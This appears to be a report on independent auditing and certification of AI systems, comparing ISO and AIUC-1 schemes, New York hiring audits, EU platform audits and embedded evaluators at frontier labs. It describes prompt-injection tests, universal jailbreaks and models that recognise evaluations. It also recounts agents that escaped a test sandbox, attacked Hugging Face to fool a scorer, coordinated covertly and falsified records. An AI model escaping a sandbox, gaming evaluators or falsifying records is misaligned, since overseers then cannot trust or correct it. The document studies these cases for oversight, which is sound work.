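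The clearinghouse would also have to withstand political pressure. The proposal says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and gives this as a reason for Congress to set out the agencies' role in overseeing private auditors. But officials who can influence assignments could send friendly auditors to companies they like and hostile ones to companies they don't. A published lottery would be harder to abuse than case-by-case matching.

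AI proposals discuss re-checks less than any other part of the Gujarat design, and re-checks may be hard to copy. The engineers could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and measure the same gas with the same equipment. A second AI team could repeat a test if the developer kept the exact model version and settings available, which an overseer could require. It would be harder for that team to repeat a judgement that managers take safety seriously. Bonuses for accuracy are even harder to copy, because they need a true answer to compare with the auditor's, and for rare disasters there usually isn't one.

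Duflo and colleagues cite economic theory that offers one way around this, in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, an overseer could plant a known weakness in a copy of a model, or a false entry in a set of safety records, and count how many auditors report it. This would measure skill and honesty together and cost far less than repeating whole audits, although auditors might learn to recognize planted flaws.

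### Ties to developers and to a movement

People also worry about ties other than money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also attacked individual evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger.

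The non-profit METR has drawn both complaints. It investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

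The two complaints are about opposite biases. Someone with friends or a spouse at a developer might judge it too leniently, while someone who believes AI could cause a catastrophe might exaggerate a finding. Critics can make both charges against the same person. Neither Curi's report nor METR's reply shows that a tie changed a result. Disclosure and recusal would deal with a marriage or a recent job fairly well. A conflict rule about beliefs is much harder to write, and one that barred everyone who worries about AI would exclude many of the people who know how to test it. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

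The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, but each would be judging a competitor. Accounting firms reviewed one another before 2002, and those reviews didn't prevent the Enron scandal.

In Gujarat, the same audit firms gave false readings for clients who could drop them and more accurate readings for plants that couldn't, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms. An AI evaluator's friendships or beliefs might be harder to remove than a commercial motive. Re-checks work better here than rules about who may be an auditor, because a second team with different ties can expose a wrong finding without proving why the first team got it wrong.

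## What an AI auditor can certify

A second audit team can show that the first got something wrong only if both teams apply the same criteria, as financial auditors mostly do. Accounting rules generally require a company to value unsold goods at what they cost or what they will sell for, whichever is lower. If a shop paid $100,000 for coats that will now sell for $70,000, any competent auditor will expect the accounts to value them at $70,000. Two auditors may disagree about what the coats will sell for, but they agree that this is the amount to estimate.

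AI auditors can already use several sets of criteria, from standards for how a company manages its AI work to direct tests of a model. So far, the criteria auditors can apply most consistently are the least useful for judging whether a model is dangerous.

### Criteria that two auditors would apply alike

Audit criteria should be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. If no suitable criteria exist, the organisation responsible for the AI system or the party commissioning the audit might choose the criteria, and the commissioning party would judge whether they suit its purpose. A developer that commissions an audit of its own model fills both roles, so it could choose the criteria and approve them.

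Auditors can start from a published framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. But they have to add to it themselves, as a practitioner quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* explained. If a framework calls for companies to monitor their chatbots for harmful answers, one auditor might expect staff to read 1,000 conversations a week, while another accepts a monthly meeting. A company that only held the meeting would then fail the first audit and pass the second.

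Researchers haven't settled on a method either. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on audits that examine a whole AI system, including how the model interacts with its data, its users and other software. The review screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of those, 38 propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one. At most two of the 58, or fewer than 5 percent, cite an established standard or certification. The 58 documents contain more than 28 approaches and cover 33 qualities to assess, such as robustness, fairness and trust.

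Fewer than half of the documents use the word "auditor", and most of those don't explain what qualifies someone to be one. Nearly three-quarters rely on internal auditing, often because outsiders couldn't get the necessary access. One study claimed to audit systems that detect skin cancer but measured only the models inside them. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work is closer to evaluation than to a formal audit.

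The literature search ended in November 2024 and favoured academic publications, so it missed the commercial schemes launched since. The result is still a bad sign for certifiers, who have no method that researchers have tested and agreed on.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

An organisation that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 first decides which parts of its AI work to include. It writes an AI policy, names the people responsible, and assesses the risks and how its systems could affect individuals and society. It then works through 38 controls in an annex to the standard, such as recording where training data came from, and must justify any it leaves out. It must then monitor its systems, respond to problems and review the whole arrangement regularly. The certifier checks all this on the usual three-year cycle.

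Two certifiers should be able to agree on whether a developer has a risk assessment and follows it, even if neither would have reached the developer's conclusions. If the developer rates the risk of criminals using its model for cyberattacks as "medium" and accepts that risk, the certifier checks that the developer followed its own method and that someone with authority approved the result. A competitor that rates the same risk "high" and adds safeguards can hold the same certificate.

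Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold an ISO certificate for AI management. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, points out that this doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias. She still thinks the certificate is valuable to nervous corporate customers, because it is evidence that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI. Some certificates cover only part of a company's AI operations, so customers also have to check that the scope includes the service they are buying.

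There seems to be no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The 2024 ISO survey, as presented by Global STD, covers 16 standards, including one with only 26 certificates worldwide, but not ISO/IEC 42001. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, cites a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of organisations planned to pursue a framework like ISO/IEC 42001 soon. BSI found that 26 percent of organisations were taking steps to align with the standard, which is probably closer to actual take-up but still an overestimate.

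ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for auditing AI management to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. According to ISO (2025), it should help certifiers show that they are competent, consistent and reliable, and accreditors can assess them against it. Anthropic had announced its certificate six months earlier, so its certifier worked without these rules. The British accreditor UKAS approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 only in January 2026.

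The new rules should make it less likely that one certifier passes a company that another would fail, but they don't add a safety threshold to ISO/IEC 42001.

### European standards for high-risk AI

In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published their first standard written to support the EU's AI Act. It covers how suppliers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, it will become a harmonised standard and carry a legal presumption of conformity. More standards are being prepared on subjects such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity.

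The published standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but has a narrower purpose. An ISO certificate covers how an organisation manages AI in general, and the organisation has considerable freedom to set its own aims. The European standard has to follow the Act, which lists what a supplier's quality system must include, such as procedures for testing the product, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that sells software for screening job applicants could decide which incidents were serious enough to escalate, but under the Act it will have to tell a regulator if the software has led to unlawful discrimination.

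ISO certification therefore helps companies prepare for the Act but does not give them legal protection, according to ISACA. Bologa expects companies to adopt both standards, and thinks small suppliers may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

The European standards are probably the closest thing AI has to accounting rules, since they support a public law and apply to named kinds of product. They will still leave a lot to judgement. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard can't easily set one number for both tumour detection and exam marking. Most suppliers will apply the standards without an outside auditor, and the standards don't cover general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude.

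### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 goes further towards testing what a product does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or editing code with little supervision. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

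Certification has two parts. An accredited auditor reviews the vendor's policies and controls once a year. BSI, for example, offers an audit of governance, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC itself runs the technical tests, in which it tries to make the agent misbehave. In an attack known as prompt injection, a tester might hide an instruction in an email to see whether an agent that reads it will forward private files. AIUC tests thousands of scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the tests at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

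KPMG, which has had one of its own agents certified under AIUC-1, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lets certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public security registry. These companies mostly build products on top of frontier developers' models, so an auditor may not be able to inspect the model that determines most of what the agent does. The Schwartz Reisman Institute noted in 2024 that nobody had worked out which company in the chain should answer for which claim. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca in which dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what the auditors could examine.

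The security specialist Lenny Zeltser found other weaknesses in AIUC-1 (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). It doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. In the safety and society areas, a vendor can satisfy some requirements with documents alone. A buyer who sees "safety" on a certificate would probably assume that somebody had tested the agent for it.

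AIUC also combines several roles that ISO certification keeps apart. It writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies being paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if they certified bad agents. That gives AIUC a good reason to test for faults that lead to frequent claims, such as wrong refunds or leaked data, but less reason to look for harms that nobody could trace to the agent or that would cost far more than the policy's limit.

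In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which is responsible for SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering a combined assurance. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive and independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, for AI agents.

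Each scheme supplies something the other lacks. An established profession carries out SOC 2 audits, but the SOC 2 criteria were last formally revised in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. According to the wiki State of AI, a SOC 2 auditor can check whether a company tested its AI for bias but doesn't judge whether the results were fair. The AICPA has proposed an update to the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The combined product could become common quickly because many software buyers already ask for SOC 2. However, "business risk" mostly means risk to the companies that sell and use the agent.

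### Testing a model for dangerous abilities

Frontier developers need to support much harder claims, for example that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen, or that its safeguards will stop it from doing so. An auditor can do little more than try to disprove these claims.

If testers get a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, they have shown that it has the ability. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have asked in the wrong way. More attempts help, but only up to a point. When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the highest success rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, comes from

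(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

If an AI agent resists all 3,000 attacks in a test, the true success rate of such attacks could still be 0.1 percent. An agent that faced a million similar attacks a year might fail to resist 1,000 of them. Even that estimate assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test. Financial auditors also work from samples, but they draw them from a fixed list of transactions, and the way they request an invoice doesn't change what it contains.

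The result also depends on how hard the testers try. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute says its experts found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get round a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But the time they needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The newer model would therefore have passed a one-hour test but failed a ten-hour one.

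A certificate could state how much effort the safeguards withstood. Underwriters Laboratories has long rated safes this way. A TL-15 safe has resisted skilled attackers with specified tools for 15 minutes of working time. An AI certificate could state that five experts with a certain level of access failed to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. Two auditors could apply that criterion in much the same way, although the experts' skill would be harder to standardise than a drill. The comparison also understates the danger, because someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online for others to use, which a burglar can't do with an opened safe.

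Models may also behave differently under test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 examples as test material or records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but one that did might pass a safety test and then act differently with customers.

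Some evidence suggests that models adjust to their audience. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to staff of an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so an auditor can't detect the effect just by reading the reasoning.

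Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no cues that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, because ordinary use shows how a model behaves without those cues but will rarely include a serious attempt to make a pathogen.

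Finally, an auditor's findings apply to a model that may soon change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had started flattering users excessively. The update had done well on OpenAI's routine tests, but none measured flattery. A certificate issued the week before the update would have described a version that most customers were no longer using.

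An auditor can't assume that a small update affects only what the developer meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time, while the original almost never did. Ideally, auditors would repeat all their tests after an update. Developers can automate many of them cheaply, but 40 hours of attacks by human experts cost nearly as much the second time. If a model were updated monthly and tested quarterly, eight of the year's 12 versions would go untested. A company that rents a model from a frontier developer may not know about every change.

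### Auditing controls and legal duties

Supporters of an audit market reply that auditors can do useful work without measuring safety, by checking what the developer did. The audit firm Linford & Co, quoted by State of AI, says auditors can't offer "reasonable assurance on the output of AI" but can offer it on the controls around the AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute likewise argued that certification could begin with governance, management systems and risk assessment while researchers worked on the rest. It pointed out that engineers had long certified safety-critical software through structured risk assessment, even when they couldn't list every possible failure.

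The table applies this distinction to some claims a developer might want an auditor to support.

| Claim | Could an auditor support it now? | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Every major risk has a named owner | Yes, from records and interviews | Whether the owner could delay a release |
| The developer ran its promised tests before release | Yes, from complete test logs | Whether they were good tests |
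| The developer released the same version it tested | Yes, by comparing digital fingerprints of the files | The effect of later updates |
| No single employee can copy the model | Largely, by trying it as well as reading the policy | Unknown security flaws; several insiders acting together |
| An agent resisted 3,000 listed attacks | Yes, by repeating them on the same version | Attacks not on the list |
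| Five experts found no universal jailbreak in 40 hours | Yes, as a record of that attempt | What better or more patient attackers would find |
| The model can't help a novice make a pathogen | Only if the model is clearly too weak | Ways of drawing out the ability that nobody has tried |

Some of these audits would be worth having. A developer that claims to test every model before release may be skipping tests when a deadline approaches, and outsiders can find out only through an audit. A check on who can copy the model could also help prevent theft.

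Checking controls takes more than reading documents. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. An accounting firm would therefore have to hire machine learning engineers even for an audit limited to controls.

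Michael Power's criticism applies to this kind of audit more than any other, because the audit tempts a developer to build procedures for the auditor's benefit. When a company corrects its accounts, the correction can show that its financial controls failed. But an AI developer with weak controls may avoid a disaster by luck, and nobody would be able to tell whether luck or the controls had prevented it. Auditors can establish that a developer keeps its promises, but it will take much longer to learn which promises prevent accidents.

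Legal duties can be as hard to judge as technical ones. Suppose a developer in Illinois commits in its published framework to running ten tests before each release, but runs the tenth a week late. One auditor might call this substantial compliance, and another a material departure from the law. Illinois requires the audit report to describe only material departures, so the first auditor could leave out the late test. Legislators could largely solve this by requiring auditors to list every missed commitment, so readers could decide which ones matter.

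## What the first audits of AI systems have found

Two laws already require outside audits of AI systems. A New York City law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire, and an EU law covers the largest online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Frontier developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises, although no law requires it. Nobody has compared audited AI systems with similar unaudited ones, as Duflo and colleagues did with factories in Gujarat, so there is no good estimate of how much harm these audits have prevented. The evidence is better on who complies, what auditors report and how companies react to bad news.

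### Hiring software in New York

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Such a tool might score CVs or rank recorded interviews. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then compares each group with the one it selects most often:

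impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 25 percent of men and 20 percent of women to the next round, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

Two auditors should get the same ratio from the same data, but they may start with different data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. They also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

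The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide bias. Suppose two employers have equal numbers of male and female applicants. At one, the tool selects 50 percent of men and 25 percent of women, and at the other it selects 25 percent of men and 50 percent of women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5, but in the pooled data the tool selects 37.5 percent of both sexes, so the ratio is 1. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits done under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself. Both work for Eticas, a firm that sells bias audits.

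Most employers seem to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits by 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

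Employers that posted no audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it doesn't need an audit without telling anyone. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

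An employer that gets a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. A published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, whereas the fine under Local Law 144 is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Fines can accumulate daily, but only if the city notices the violation.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at 32 companies where the agency had found one, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according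 to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints don't fill that gap, because applicants who don't know that software screened them don't know to complain.

The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Better enforcement would catch more employers that plainly need an audit, but the narrow definition would still let many others exempt themselves. New York therefore required outside audits without creating much of a market for them, because employers lose so little by going without one.

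### Large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves companies less room to exempt themselves. The European Commission names the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act. Most of the auditors come from the Big Four accounting firms. Exceptions include FTI Consulting, which audited X, and the AI testing firm Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia.

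The auditor's conclusion on each obligation can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of 19 platforms got a negative opinion, and Wikipedia was the exception. Compact's *From regulation to reality* explains that "negative" includes both adverse opinions and qualified ones, in which the auditor objects only to particular points. In the second round, published in November and December 2025, 19 of 23 platforms got a negative opinion (Compact, 2026).

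Those results sound worse than they are. KPMG (2026) found that only 6 percent of opinions in the second round were negative, down from 11 percent in the first. It must have been counting conclusions on individual obligations, since most of the platforms failed overall. The two sets of figures are easy to reconcile. If a platform has 40 obligations and a separate 6 percent chance of failing each one, the chance that it fails at least one is

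1 − 0.94⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92 percent

A platform with one minor fault can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignores half the law. Few companies get an adverse opinion on their financial controls, but nearly every platform audited under the DSA gets a negative one. To tell platforms apart, readers have to go through the individual conclusions, and X's second report alone runs to 86 pages.

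The fall from 11 to 6 percent may mean platforms fixed some of the faults their auditors had reported. But the second round also included four new platforms, and at least one company had changed its auditor. KPMG sells such audits, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement.

X was the company that changed auditors, replacing FTI with BDO for the next round. FTI had been more critical than other auditors and had given unfavourable conclusions on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) presents the change as X's response to this criticism. A company can have other reasons to change auditors, such as price, but critics of the client-pays model expect this kind of switch, and the Act allows it.

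Other auditors were more reluctant to judge. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), based on most of the first round's reports, criticises auditors for leaving gaps without good reason and for avoiding questions about what the law means. It finds them especially weak on "systemic risks", such as harm to public debate or to children's health, and on the role of recommender algorithms in those risks. Auditors often tested platforms against benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves.

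Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act face a difficulty similar to the one in certifying AI models. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and an auditor can check this in a few minutes by looking for the setting. It also requires them to assess and reduce the risk that their design harms teenagers' mental health, but it doesn't say how much harm is too much. An auditor who accepts the platform's own benchmark can give a clear answer without judging the risk.

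Solarova and Pecher (2026) compared what auditors did in three narrower areas: restrictions on profiling minors, transparency about recommender algorithms, and limits on adverts that use sensitive data. They found that methods were inconsistent and often lacked technical depth. They recommended that auditors simulate users and record what the algorithm shows them. To check whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, for example, an auditor could register accounts as 15-year-olds, give them different interests and see whether their adverts diverge, which reading the platform's advertising policy would not reveal.

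After a critical audit, a platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law, but doesn't need an audit to do so. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The investigation began in 2023, before X's first audit, so the audit can't have prompted it. Auditors may have made the Commission's work easier since then, but there is little public evidence that they have.

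### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

The clearest case of outsiders establishing facts about an AI system came after an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI asked METR to investigate how the agents had behaved and why, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

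METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

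The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but thought the scorer would disqualify them for having got them in the wrong way. Many press reports had wrongly said that the agents attacked to steal the answers. A developer that believed those reports might protect only its answer keys, leaving the agents with the same reason to attack.

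The investigators' findings improved as OpenAI gave them more data. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, during which they worked from transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them nearly every transcript from agents that had used the main message board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. An auditor who accepts the first sample a company offers could easily make similar mistakes.

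About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified. The falsifications that the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. Financial auditors also deal with forged records, but they don't expect the accounting software to be the forger. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

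OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. They also couldn't investigate similar message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They couldn't run new tests on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it provides almost none about whether OpenAI is now safe.

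METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for the work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR said that the report explained every omission that was important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. Bak-Coleman used an invented evaluator to illustrate this worry, but METR's admission shows that the pressure is real even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. An evaluator with a legal right of access would feel much less of it.

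### Longer access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after details of the breach caused alarm, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators longer access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues.

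METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access.

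METR's first long report from Anthropic came out in November, and the work was done on less generous terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, started in August, before the October announcement, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. These estimates bear directly on automated AI research, one of Amodei's four dangers, and outsiders could hardly have made them without internal data.

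However, readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Investors can't see an auditor's working papers either, but PCAOB inspectors can, whereas nobody has a similar right to re-check METR's work.

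METR also disagreed with its host when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research. It accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Customers could not learn of a disagreement like this from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

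OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls embedded assessors. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models to help monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
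| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work. If OpenAI controls the work, it could even count as first-party assessment under ISO's definitions. The other three are more clearly trying to inform the public.

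OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential material from its reports and to delay publication. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

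Transluce has a tighter restriction. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot.

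Critics complained that this wasn't the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Those messages can matter a good deal, because staff may discuss a skipped test there long before anyone records it in a formal document. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

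### How the audits compare

| | New York hiring audits | EU platform audits | Evaluators at frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | City law, but employers judge whether it covers them | EU law; the Commission names the platforms | The developer's invitation and public promises |
| Standard | A formula with no pass mark | Duties in the Act, partly measured by platforms' own benchmarks | Questions agreed with the developer |
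| Access | Hiring data from employers or software vendors | A legal right to relevant data and premises | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Publication | A summary of the results | The report, minus confidential material | A report, subject to the developer's redactions |
| Consequence of a bad result | None under this law | The platform must respond; the Commission may fine it | None required |

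New York's law requires a yearly outside audit, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, but it has worked more like the GDPR, though without the large fines. Companies interpret a loosely defined duty for themselves, and the regulator checks few of them.

The DSA audits are much closer to Sarbanes-Oxley. Large companies must buy one every year, the same four accounting firms do most of them, and a regulator can punish the underlying faults. But the EU has no detailed auditing standard to make auditors' methods alike, and no equivalent of the PCAOB, whose inspections are the part of Sarbanes-Oxley that most clearly improved audits.

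The frontier evaluations don't closely resemble any of the usual precedents. They are voluntary, like ISO certification, but they have no common standard and end in a critical report instead of a certificate. The compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will be narrower than METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings.
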